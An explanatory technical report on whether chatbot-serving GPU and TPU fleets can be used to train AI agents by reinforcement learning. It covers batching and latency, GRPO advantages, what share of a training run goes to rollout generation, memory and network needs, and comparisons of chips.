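# Using chatbot-serving data centers to train AI agents by reinforcement learning

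## What serving a chatbot and training an agent demand of a data center

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. A company that offers a chatbot keeps copies of those weights loaded on specialized chips, often thousands of them. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, TPUs. The chips and sites the company uses to serve live users are its serving fleet.

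The same companies train their models to work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps by running code, searching the web or operating a computer. The main method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Attempting a task mostly means running the model, which a serving fleet already does. Whether a company can use its serving fleet to train agents, and how much training it would get, depends on what each kind of work needs from the chips and the cables between them.

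### Answering users

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase of inference, prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. In the second, decode, they write the output one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text on each pass, the server stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache (short for "key" and "value", two sets of numbers that later tokens draw on). This cache takes a lot of memory. Llama 2 13B, a small, older model from Meta, needs 26 GB for its weights and another 6.7 GB for the KV cache of a single 8,192-token conversation, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

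Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy because it processes hundreds or thousands of tokens at once. During decode, those units are idle most of the time, because each pass yields only one token per user but the chip still has to read the weights from memory. Servers therefore use batching, which means decoding for many users together so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. The textbook's example is a model with 30 billion weights on 16 TPUs. A decode step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds with 4 users in the batch and about 21 milliseconds with 256. The larger batch makes each user wait about eight times longer per token, but the chips produce nearly eight times as many tokens per second. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that serving without batching can cost a thousand times more.

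A company can't just pick the biggest batch, though, because users are waiting for replies. Its fleet has to meet a latency target, a response time that must hold for nearly all requests (usually 99%). Engineers commonly set one target for the time to the first token, which depends on prefill, and another for the time per token after that. Training attempts are less urgent because no user is waiting for them. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system for running both kinds of work on the same GPUs, relies on this difference because users' requests have targets in milliseconds, while training attempts can tolerate delays of seconds.

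Most large models do not fit on one chip, so the server splits each copy across several chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The copies exchange almost no traffic with each other, because each handles its own requests at its own pace. A serving fleet can therefore be spread across several cities. The copies are not always fully independent. A conversation's next message takes less computation on a machine that still holds its KV cache, and many operators run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the cache between them. Neither of these requires the whole fleet to synchronize.

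### Pretraining ties the chips together

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token over a large body of text. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every chip holds the same weights and processes its own slice of the text. It uses that slice to compute a gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would improve the predictions. At the end of every step, all the chips combine their gradients before changing the weights, so that their copies stay identical.

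The volume of that exchange depends on the size of the model and not on how much text each chip has processed. A chip with too little text per step therefore finishes its arithmetic early and waits for the network. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* gives the condition for avoiding the wait as

$$\frac{B}{X} > \frac{C}{W}$$

where $B$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $X$ the number of chips, $C$ the operations a chip performs per second and $W$ the bandwidth of its links in bytes per second. For Google's TPU v5p, using its links along one axis, the right-hand side is about 2,550 tokens per chip. The textbook's batch for Llama 3 70B, 16 million tokens, could then keep some 6,300 chips busy. Make the links a hundred times slower and the same batch keeps only about 63 busy. Bigger batches help up to a point, but their returns diminish as the gradients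 become nearly free of noise. Companies have therefore put pretraining chips close together and spent heavily on the network between them.

### One cycle of agentic reinforcement learning

RL comes after pretraining and has a different shape. Suppose the task is to repair a bug in a software project. One cycle goes like this:

1. A rollout server, meaning a machine that runs the current model to generate attempts, prefills the description of the task and decodes a first action, perhaps a command to open a file.
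2. The environment, which is the software the agent acts in, carries out the command and returns the result. It is usually an isolated virtual machine. Most environments run on servers with ordinary processors and no GPUs, as Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out.
3. The rollout server prefills the result and decodes the next action, and this back-and-forth continues until the agent finishes or hits a length limit. The whole attempt, with its tool calls and the replies to them, is one rollout.
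4. A checker gives the rollout a reward, here 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they fail. (Where no such test exists, another model can grade the work against a rubric.)
5. The trainer, a group of chips set aside for this job, computes new weights from a batch of finished rollouts.
6. The trainer sends the new weights to the rollout servers, a step known as weight transfer, and the next cycle begins.

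Step 3 can take a long time. In one training run by Chen, Cheang and Patel (*RL Systems Mind the Gap*, 2026, also from SemiAnalysis), the average number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51 as the model learned.

If the trainer waits for the last rollout of every batch, expensive chips sit idle, so many systems train and generate rollouts at the same time. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a system for training phone agents that does this on separate groups of GPUs. With this overlap, some rollouts are stale, meaning they come from a model that is already a few updates behind the trainer. Other systems keep the rounds distinct. *SAIL* (2026), on agents for scientific work, describes a system that separates the trainer, the rollout servers and the environments, and synchronizes the weights between rounds.

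The trainer is, in effect, a small pretraining cluster whose chips need fast links to combine gradients. Rollout servers are much more like a serving fleet. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes ByteDance's weight-transfer system, calls the groups of rollout chips loosely coupled, meaning that each group holds a full copy of the model and moves at its own pace. Each group needs tasks, access to environments and, every few minutes to tens of minutes, new weights from outside.

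The weights sent between the two sides take up far more data than the generated text sent back. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, each with a limit of 32,768 tokens for most of the run. Even if every attempt had reached that limit, the text would come to about 1 GB at four bytes per token. The weights can take up several terabytes, according to Ye and colleagues, and every group needs them.

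### How rewards become an update

The trainer still has to turn a list of rewards into changes to the weights. Among open models the standard method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) or some variant of it, Chen and colleagues report. (Patel and AJ expected the closed labs to stay with versions of an older method, proximal policy optimization or PPO.) PPO uses a second model to predict how well an attempt should go, so that there is something to compare the reward with. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to save the cost of that second model. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward becomes the standard of comparison. Each rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ gets an advantage

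$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts at the bug pass the tests, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The trainer then changes the weights to make the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely, with each failure counting a third as much as each success.

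If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the company has paid for eight rollouts that change nothing. This happens often. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of a uniform group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is about 66% for a 5% success rate and groups of eight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the share of uniform groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 math problems with known solve rates. They also calculated how large a group must be for its average update to reach 95% of the strength that an unlimited group would give. It takes 11 attempts for a task the model solves half the time and 69 for one it solves 5% of the time.

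Harder tasks take more inference per useful update. Groups of 8 or 16 attempts are usual, but Chen and colleagues mention 64 for writing GPU code, which is difficult. In agent training, each attempt may involve dozens of tool calls.

### Three kinds of link

How far apart the pieces of this cycle can be depends on the speed of the network links between them, which varies widely. The industry calls the three tiers of links scale-up (inside a rack), scale-out (across a cluster) and scale-across (between data centers), as in NVIDIA's *The Network Defines the AI Data Center*. The figures below use NVIDIA's Rubin generation for the first two tiers and the range given by Gao and colleagues for the third. Network engineers usually count in bits and chip makers in bytes (eight bits each), so the table converts everything to bytes.

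| Link | Bandwidth | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack of 72 GPUs | 3,600 GB/s per GPU, counting both directions | about 0.6 seconds |
| Across a cluster | 200 GB/s per GPU | 5 seconds |
| Between sites | 1.25 to 25 GB/s per link | 40 seconds to 13 minutes |

The times come from simple division and assume a perfect connection, so real transfers take longer. The last row reflects common arrangements rather than a physical limit, since a company can lay more fiber. Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large enough to determine what can go where. The chips that share one copy of a big model belong in the same rack if possible, while a trainer can extend over a cluster. Users' messages and finished rollouts are small enough to cross any of these links. New weights are harder to place because they are large and must be sent to the rollout servers repeatedly.

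Location matters because serving fleets often aren't next to the trainers. In the arrangement that Gao and colleagues describe as common, the training and rollout clusters share a site and a fast network, while the serving clusters may be in other data centers.

### Two degrees of conversion

"Using the serving fleet for RL" can mean two different things. In a rollout-only conversion, the fleet generates rollouts for a trainer located elsewhere. The machines keep doing inference, but they also have to receive new weights often enough, reach the environments and send back the results. If they still serve users too, the rollouts should be preemptible, meaning that the company can interrupt them whenever a user needs the machine. Ye and colleagues list a similar arrangement, with rollouts in a separate data center, among the patterns that RL systems now use. One reason they give is that the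 trainer's site may lack GPUs suited to inference.

A full-loop conversion demands much more because the fleet also runs the trainer, which lets a site train agents without help from any other. Some of the chips must combine gradients over a fast network, and they need more memory. A common training setup takes 10 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for inference at the same precision, because the optimizer (the procedure that applies the gradients) keeps running statistics on every weight. The environments also need somewhere to run.

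Fungibility is the degree to which capacity built for one use can be used for another without much loss. On the same set of chips, it could be high for a rollout-only conversion and low for a full-loop one, so an answer is of little use unless it is clear which conversion it refers to. Pretraining on a serving fleet is a separate question, and would be harder than either conversion because every chip would have to take part in the gradient exchange.

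Patel and AJ argued in June 2025 that RL needs a great deal of inference and that the computing "does not need to be in the same location." They said at least one lab was already using idle inference clusters to generate synthetic training data. They described this computing as effectively free, because a company has to own enough chips for its busiest hour anyway.

This is only suggestive evidence for converting a serving fleet to agent training. The lab is unnamed, and synthetic data is easier to produce than RL rollouts because the model that writes it doesn't need new weights every few minutes. Patel and AJ's other example, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, was trained by RL on machines around the world, but it was a reasoning model, and training one need not involve long sessions in virtual machines. Patel and AJ themselves wrote that "the jury is out" on how far RL can spread. Their claim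 could also fail in two ways. Rollouts might be a smaller part of the work than they supposed, so that borrowed servers would speed up training only a little. Even if rollouts are nearly all of the work, distant servers might get their new weights too late to be of much use.

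## Measuring how much of a training run is rollout generation

Published figures for the share of RL that goes into generating rollouts range from just under half to more than 95%. They vary because the training runs differ and because people measured different quantities. "Dominated by inference" can refer to time, chips or arithmetic, and the share for the same run differs depending on which is measured.

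Suppose 80 chips generate rollouts for an hour, and then 20 other chips train on the results for half an hour while the 80 wait. Rollouts take 67% of the wall-clock time and occupy 80% of the chips. In chip-hours, counting each chip only while it works, they take 80 out of 90, or 89%. They could still account for less than half of the arithmetic, because a chip performs far fewer operations per second when decoding than when training.

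For a company thinking of lending its serving fleet to RL, chip-hours matter most, because they measure the work that other machines could take over. Most papers report wall-clock time instead. That is a fair substitute if the same chips alternate between generating and training, but it means little if separate groups of chips work at the same time, because both groups may be running all day. Papers also confuse the two measures. *SortedRL* (2026), for example, says rollouts dominate the duration of training, then in the next sentence puts them at 70% of "computational resources."

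### Counting the arithmetic

Let $N$ be the number of active parameters, the weights that a model uses for each token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active. Inference consists of forward passes, in which each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about $2N$ operations. Training needs the same forward pass and then a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The backward pass takes about $4N$ operations per token because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Training therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token, three times as many as generation.

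Now say the rollout servers generate $T$ tokens and the trainer uses a fraction $f$ of them. Generation's share of the arithmetic is

$$\frac{2NT}{2NT + 6NfT} = \frac{1}{1+3f}$$

Generation is 25% of the arithmetic in an RL run if the trainer uses every generated token, and 45% if it uses 40% of them. By this measure, generation makes up most of the run only if the company discards more than two-thirds of the tokens it generates.

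### From arithmetic to chip-hours

Chips do not work at the same rate in both jobs. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that it achieves in practice, and it is low in decoding. Dividing each side's operations by its utilization, $u_g$ for generation and $u_t$ for training, gives the share of chip-hours:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3f \, (u_g/u_t)}$$

The last column below uses 5% for generation and 30% for training. These rates are illustrative and come from no particular system.

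| Fraction of tokens the trainer uses | Generation's share of arithmetic | Generation's share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 91% |

So the same run can be 45% inference measured by arithmetic operations and 83% measured by chip-hours. The chip-hour share depends heavily on the assumed rates. If better software raised generation from 5% to 15% of peak, that share would fall to 63%.

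The formula leaves out any extra scoring passes over finished rollouts. PPO, for example, uses a critic to predict rewards and often a reference model (a frozen earlier copy that keeps the new model from drifting too far). *RLHFSpec* (2025) treats these passes as a separate stage between generation and training. One pass by a model of the same size adds $2N$ per token, which would lower generation's share of the arithmetic from 45% to 38% when $f$ is 0.4. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a report on an open-source RL framework, found that the scoring stage took 5 to 21% of total time for Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Scoring passes are also inference, so a serving fleet could run them.

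Shared text can further increase training's share of the computation. When several attempts have the same opening, a rollout server can process it once and keep it in the KV cache, while a simple trainer processes it again for every attempt, so the effective $f$ can exceed 1. *psRL* (2026) argues that speeding up rollouts alone is not enough, because most work on RL efficiency assumes separate, linear attempts and newer agent training breaks this assumption. Its solution is for the trainer to share the common text across attempts as well.

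The formula also leaves out the time chips spend waiting, which has to be measured. Chips may wait for an environment to respond or for the last few rollouts of a batch to finish.

### Profiles of agent training

Gao and colleagues profiled two small training runs before building ROSE, their system for sharing GPUs between users and rollouts, and found that rollouts took over 70% of the wall-clock time. They trained Qwen3-8B on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling through holes, and Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Each run lasted five steps on 16 H800s (export versions of NVIDIA's H100 with slower links), with groups of eight attempts and a limit of 32,000 tokens per response. The runs were synchronous, meaning that each step's training began only after all its rollouts had finished.

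In the same profile, prefill accounted for 77% of the tokens in the 8B run and 86% in the 32B run, because every tool result and game state has to go through the model before the agent can act again. Prefill uses a chip's arithmetic units much better than decode does, which changes the result of the chip-hours formula. Suppose prefill reached the same 30% of peak as training while decode stayed at 5%. With 77% of tokens in prefill, the rollout servers would average about 14%. If the trainer used 40% of all the tokens, generation's share of chip-hours would then be 64% instead of 83%. A server only gets this benefit if it avoids repeatedly reprocessing earlier text. Gao and colleagues found that reusing the KV cache raised rollout throughput by up to 3.4 times when GPUs were scarce. NVIDIA (2026), which sells hardware for this work, also lists repeated context among the main causes of wasted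 rollout capacity.

Generation was less dominant in an earlier profile by the same team. In *ROLLART*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from software projects, using 32 H800s. An average successful step took 366 seconds. Generation took 54% of that time, training took 23%, and starting up environments took 15%. Steps in which environments failed were much longer. They concluded that their mixed profile "invalidates the common assumption of overwhelming generation dominance."

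The two profiles are closer than they look. ROSE's 70% covers the whole rollout stage, including any time when the model waits for an environment. ROLLART's 54% covers only generation, and adding environment start-up brings it to 69%. Counting only generation and training, generation accounts for 54 out of 77, or 70%, of ROLLART's time. The 15% spent on start-up still matters when estimating what borrowed GPUs could do, because more GPUs will not make a virtual machine boot faster.

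*PEARL* (2026) reports a higher figure on SWE-bench, again with Qwen3-8B. Rollouts took 81.8% of the time even though they had four times as many GPUs as training. If the two phases alternated, rollouts accounted for about 95% of the chip-hours in use, because the larger group of GPUs also ran for longer. All three profiles use models with at most 32 billion weights, far smaller than the models companies serve to the public.

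### Four larger runs

Chen, Cheang and Patel of SemiAnalysis ran larger experiments in 2026, all on coding tasks, with separate groups of chips for rollout generation and training. In the table, the rollout share of chips is the fraction they assigned to rollout generation. The last column excludes the trainer's waiting time and counts the rollout servers as always busy. For the first run, this gives 192 / (192 + 0.7 × 64), or 81%.

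| Model | Rollout chips | Trainer chips | Rollout share of chips | Time the trainer waited | Rollout share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 192 | 64 | 75% | 30% | 81% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, smaller run | 64 | 32 | 67% | 60% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 24 | 32, later 48 | 43%, later 33% | 30–60% | 42–65% |

The split of chips between training and rollouts is a poor guide to how the work is divided. GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, had as many chips for training as for rollouts, but the trainer was idle for three-quarters of the run because, when running, it used up rollouts five times as fast as the servers supplied them. Excluding the idle time, rollout generation made up about 80% of the GLM-5 run, similar to the first and third runs.

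In the last run, generation's share of chip-hours comes out nearer to half than to 80%. The trainer also waited for rollouts in this run, and Chen and colleagues class it as limited by generation, like the other three. But it had more trainer chips than rollout chips, and the trainer chips were working for a good part of the time. The range of the estimate is wide because Chen and colleagues give the waiting time only for the whole run, not for each stage. They also had the most trouble starting enough environments in this run, so the number of simultaneous rollouts changed a lot. I would not rely on the exact figure, but it is enough to show that the share isn't always 80% in agent training.

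The first run has the most detail. The trainer could use 2.75 attempts per second and the servers delivered 1.95, which is consistent with the trainer waiting about 30% of the time. The trainer reached only 10.5% of peak, far below the 30% assumed earlier, because Chen and colleagues accepted a less efficient trainer so that more of the machines could generate attempts. They also discarded 60% of the attempts they started. With $f$ = 0.4 and the trainer at 10.5%, the chip-hours formula implies that the rollout servers ran at 2 to 3% of the same peak. The true rate may be lower, because many of the discarded attempts were unfinished, so $f$ was above 0.4.

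### Where "over 90%" comes from

The most quoted figure in this literature is that rollouts take more than 90% of RL training time. At least one solid measurement supports it, but people who repeat the figure tend to omit the conditions under which it was measured.

Others often cite the OpenRLHF paper for generation's share of training time. In its 2024 version, Hu and colleagues measured 80% for Llama 2 7B on A100 GPUs. In their own framework, which uses the fast inference engine vLLM, the share was lower, at 47 to 61% across four model sizes. In April 2025, the OpenRLHF team gave a higher figure in a post for vLLM (2025), writing that long reasoning outputs can take "up to 90%" of training time. By September, *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) put the share at "typically" over 90%, citing a 2025 version of the OpenRLHF paper.

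*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how much of the training time rollouts took when models with 32 billion weights were trained on math and code using GRPO. With responses of up to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 91% of the time for math and 84% for code. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they took over 95%. The rollouts were single long answers, not agent sessions, which raises the share because nearly all the work was decoding, the phase that uses chips least efficiently. Training also had to wait for the longest answer in each batch, which raises the share further.

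Later papers merge the two lines. Ye and colleagues give "more than 90%" and cite OpenRLHF as well as He and colleagues. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (September 2026), lists 70%, 85% and over 90% as earlier measurements. One of its two references for the last figure is APRIL, which took the figure from OpenRLHF.

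Gholipour and colleagues also made their own measurements, which are lower than those in earlier work. Using records of real production requests, they found that rollouts took 49% of the average synchronous step, or 58% with longer chains of reasoning. They attribute the difference to shorter responses. That seems right, but response length can't explain all of it, because with a 16,000-token limit *SortedRL* reports 70%, while He and colleagues measured 84% and 91% with the same limit.

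### What moves the share

Discarding attempts has the most direct effect, since the discarded tokens are generated but not trained on. Teams discard attempts on purpose. In the Qwen3-235B run that threw away 60%, Chen and colleagues started more attempts than they needed and stopped once enough had finished, to avoid waiting for the slowest. Other teams keep sampling until they have enough groups with mixed rewards, since a group whose attempts all earn the same reward doesn't change the model. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way in the ROSE work, the number of rollouts in one step reached 5.7 times the intended batch. At that peak, $f$ would be about 0.18 if the extra attempts were of ordinary length.

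The choice of tasks therefore strongly affects how much rollout generation a run needs. In the GLM-5 run, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, and those attempts contributed nothing to training. If the problem set had been better chosen, with suitably hard problems in their place, the run would have needed only 45% of the rollout work to produce the same useful output, and rollout generation would have taken about 63% of chip-hours instead of 79%.

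Longer tasks also raise the share, because generation uses the chips less efficiently as rollouts get longer. Each rollout needs a larger KV cache, so fewer fit in memory together and each reading of the weights produces fewer tokens. The wait for the last few rollouts to finish also grows. The amount of arithmetic doesn't affect the share, since it increases in the same proportion for generation and training. Rollouts also get longer as a model learns. In one of He and colleagues' math runs, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. A share measured in the first few steps of a run, as in the ROSE profile, may therefore be too low for the rest of it.

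Slow tools lengthen the rollout stage without adding to the time spent generating, because the model generates nothing while it waits for a tool. A run with slow tools can therefore spend a larger share of its wall-clock time on rollouts but gain less from extra GPUs.

### How much of the share is poor balancing

A trainer that waits 74% of the time does so partly because rollouts take a lot of compute and partly because it was given too many chips. The other figures could also reflect both causes. If bad scheduling explains most of the rollout share, a company could fix its software and would have little need to borrow servers.

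Poor scheduling certainly explains some of generation's large share of training time. He et al. found GPUs idle for more than 46% of the time in existing systems. In one step, the first GPU to finish its rollouts sat unused for about 76% of the rollout phase. They measured generation's share at 91% for math. As a rough test, if a perfect scheduler removed 46 points of idle time, all from the rollout phase, generation would still take 45 of the remaining 54 points, or 83%. The same correction lowers the 84% for code to 70%.

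Real schedulers recover less than that. Zhou and colleagues start twice as many attempts as they need, stop when half have finished, and save the unfinished ones to continue in the next step. This raised rollout throughput by 22.5% on average in their tests on math problems. In a run that spends 90% of its time on rollouts, the same gain would lower that share only to 88%.

The objection is stronger against *OrchestrRL* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 14-billion-weight model on math with 40 H800s for generation and 32 for training. Generation took 1.49 times as long as training, so it used about 65% of chip-hours. It was slow partly because no single way of dividing the model across chips was fastest throughout a step. Early on, with many responses in progress, two chips per copy of the model were fastest, at 79 seconds against 139 for eight. Near the end, with only a few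 long responses left, eight chips per copy took 165 seconds and two took 208. Switching between arrangements and moving work off overloaded servers multiplied training throughput by up to 1.42 in their tests. If this run gained that much entirely from faster generation, the rollout share would drop from 65% to 57%.

Adding rollout servers also has limits, because a long attempt doesn't finish sooner when other machines are free. In the ROSE profile, giving the 8B model more GPUs did cut the average rollout time from 607 to 435 seconds, and Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to the large amount of prefill in agent tasks. In *PEARL*, rollouts still took most of the time even though they had four times as many GPUs as the trainer.

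Poor balancing therefore explains much of the gap between 80% and 95%, but even excluding idle time, most of these runs still spend between 55% and 85% of their chip-hours on rollouts. A planner would do better to start from that range than from "over 90%," and to replace it with a measurement from the company's own tasks once one is available.

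## Checking whether the serving chips can do the work

A rollout server needs enough memory for the model and its KV caches, enough memory bandwidth to decode quickly, enough chips on fast links to hold one copy of the model, and software that can replace the weights often. A serving fleet already meets most of these requirements because it runs models of similar size. But computing weight updates takes fast arithmetic, much more memory and a good network across many chips, and some serving hardware has none of these.

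### Memory for a trillion-weight model

A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 TB at one byte per weight, a common precision for serving. NVIDIA lists 141 GB of memory for its H200 GPU, so a server with eight of them holds 1,128 GB. One copy of the model fits, but it leaves only 128 GB for the KV caches of all the users or rollouts on that server. An operator would probably spread each copy over two servers or store the weights in fewer bits.

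The trainer needs far more memory. In standard mixed-precision training with Adam, the usual optimizer, each weight takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. (The earlier figure of 10 bytes leaves out the gradient and the master copy.) A trillion weights take 16 TB, which requires at least 114 H200s.

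That is a minimum, because the trainer must also store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. These can take more room than everything else. *Putting the NVIDIA DGX Station to Work at Cornell* describes RL on Qwen3-4B using nodes with four H100s. The model needs about 64 GB at 16 bytes per weight, and such a node usually has 320 GB, but the largest run that fit had a batch size of 8 with 4 rollouts.

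Offloading, which means keeping part of this data in the server's ordinary memory, lowers the number of GPUs needed. The master copy and running averages are good candidates because they make up 12 of the 16 bytes and the trainer uses them only once per update. Moving them out leaves 4 TB on the GPUs, which needs 29 H200s to hold it, before counting activations. Four eight-GPU servers would then each need 3 TB of ordinary memory for the rest. Offloading makes each update slower, because gradients have to travel out and new weights back in, and ordinary processors may have to do the optimizer's arithmetic. This delay can slow pretraining significantly, since updates happen every few seconds. It matters less in agent training, where an update may come only every few minutes.

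Chen and colleagues offloaded optimizer data in their two largest runs. Their GLM-5 trainer had 128 H200s, with 18 TB of GPU memory in total. GLM-5 has about 744 billion weights, which would take 12 TB at the full 16 bytes per weight. That would fit in principle, but they still offloaded optimizer data while training on sequences of up to 64,000 tokens. For Qwen3-235B, they offloaded activations as well. The 29-chip figure is therefore best treated as a lower bound too.

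### Arithmetic and network for weight updates

Suppose the trillion-weight model is a mixture of experts with 50 billion active weights, and each update uses 512 rollouts of 50,000 tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, an update takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, ignoring the extra work that long contexts add. The 114 H200s would finish in just under 4 minutes at 30% of their peak rate. They would take nearly 11 minutes at the 10.5% that Chen and colleagues measured in their Qwen3-235B run.

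Moving data over the network can take as long as the arithmetic. When every chip stores only a slice of the model, it has to fetch the other slices as it works through the layers. In the simplest version, each chip fetches the 2 TB of weights once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, then sends out 2 TB of gradients. Moving those 6 TB takes 2 minutes at 50 GB/s or 20 minutes at 5 GB/s, and the trainer may have to repeat the transfers if the batch doesn't fit in memory at once. Splitting the experts among chips cuts the traffic considerably, but a site with fast links inside each server and ordinary data-center networking between servers could still run rollouts well but update weights slowly.

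### Comparing the chips

The table applies the same memory calculation to several kinds of chip. The H20 and H800 specifications come from ROLLART (Gao and colleagues), and those of Google's TPU 8t and 8i come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The Rubin figures come from Tom's Hardware. For the Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that NVIDIA now sells, the memory per rack comes from Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* and the bandwidth per chip from StorageReview.

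| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak operations per second | Chips for a 1 TB serving copy | Chips for 16 TB of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit) | 13 | 200 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit) | 8 | 114 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 35 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) | 4 | 56 |
| TPU 8t | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) | 5 | 75 |
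| TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) | 4 | 56 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 0.15 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit) | 11 | 167 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | – | 2,000 | 32,000 |

The 4-bit and 16-bit speeds are not comparable, because chips run much faster at low precision and training usually needs at least some 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA lists a 16-bit speed for the H200 that is twice the one here, because it assumes that half the weights are zeros, which the chip can skip.

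General-purpose GPUs can both serve and train models. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of memory connected by fast links, so it could hold 20 serving copies of the trillion-weight model or all 16 TB of its training data. Chen and colleagues ran RL on H200s and the newer GB300s, and ChannelLife reports that Prime Intellect uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to train open models after pretraining.

Google's TPU 8i belongs in the same group, although Google introduced it as the serving half of a pair. It has 80% of the peak arithmetic rate of the training chip, the 8t, and more memory. The networks differ more, with up to 1,024 active chips in an 8i pod compared with 9,600 in an 8t pod. A thousand chips are still more than enough for the trainer in this example. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, writes that both chips can run various workloads but that specialization makes them more efficient.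 Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8i as "Optimized for inference and reinforcement learning", but also lists it as coming soon, so the label reflects Google's intentions rather than a record of use.

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China under US export limits. It has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth, which suits it to decoding. It can produce rollouts, as the ROLLART experiments below show, but is poorly suited to training. The 167 H20s needed to hold the example model would take 17 minutes per update at 30% of their peak arithmetic speed. Per operation, they would cost about 2.3 times as much as H800s at the relative prices Gao and colleagues use.

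The LPU reads its memory extremely fast but has so little that the weights of one serving copy would fill eight racks of 256 chips. NVIDIA pairs these racks with Rubin GPUs. According to StorageReview, for each token the GPUs handle attention (the part that uses the KV cache) and the LPUs handle the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. The pair could generate rollouts if new weights can be loaded often enough, but NVIDIA (2026) presents the LPU racks as inference accelerators and assigns training to the Rubin systems.

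Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, is harder to classify. Its chips serve models on a large scale: *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports a 750-megawatt deal with OpenAI. The company also mentions training when it describes itself in an Amazon press release, so "inference-only" is not quite right, but its *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) is almost entirely about generation speed. Large models have to span several wafers, and a version with much more memory is two generations away. Neither Cerebras nor NVIDIA describes an RL run on these fast-memory chips in its 2026 announcements. Their speed would suit long rollouts, and a lab could be using them privately, but planners have no published result to rely on.

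Replacing weights often is partly a software problem. Chatbot-serving software can load a model once and run it for weeks, while a rollout server may change weights several times an hour. NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, describes controls for refreshing the model without rebuilding the serving system, and names the coding company Cognition as a user while training its SWE-1.7 model. Another version of the guide labels the feature experimental. So serving software can do this work, but an operator should not assume its own version is ready.

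### Matching tasks to chips

Even among chips that can run rollouts, the best one depends on the task. In ROLLART, Gao and colleagues compared two H800s with a set of six H20s that cost about the same. Together, the H20s had 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of the H800s but less than half the arithmetic speed. Both sets ran Qwen3-8B on the FrozenLake game, which takes many turns, and on GEM-Math, which has few turns and long chains of reasoning.

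The H800s were faster on FrozenLake, taking between 53% and 98% of the H20s' time depending on the batch size, but the H20s were faster on GEM-Math, taking between 49% and 79% of the H800s' time. This is expected from the chips' specifications, because prefill dominates in FrozenLake and decode dominates in GEM-Math.

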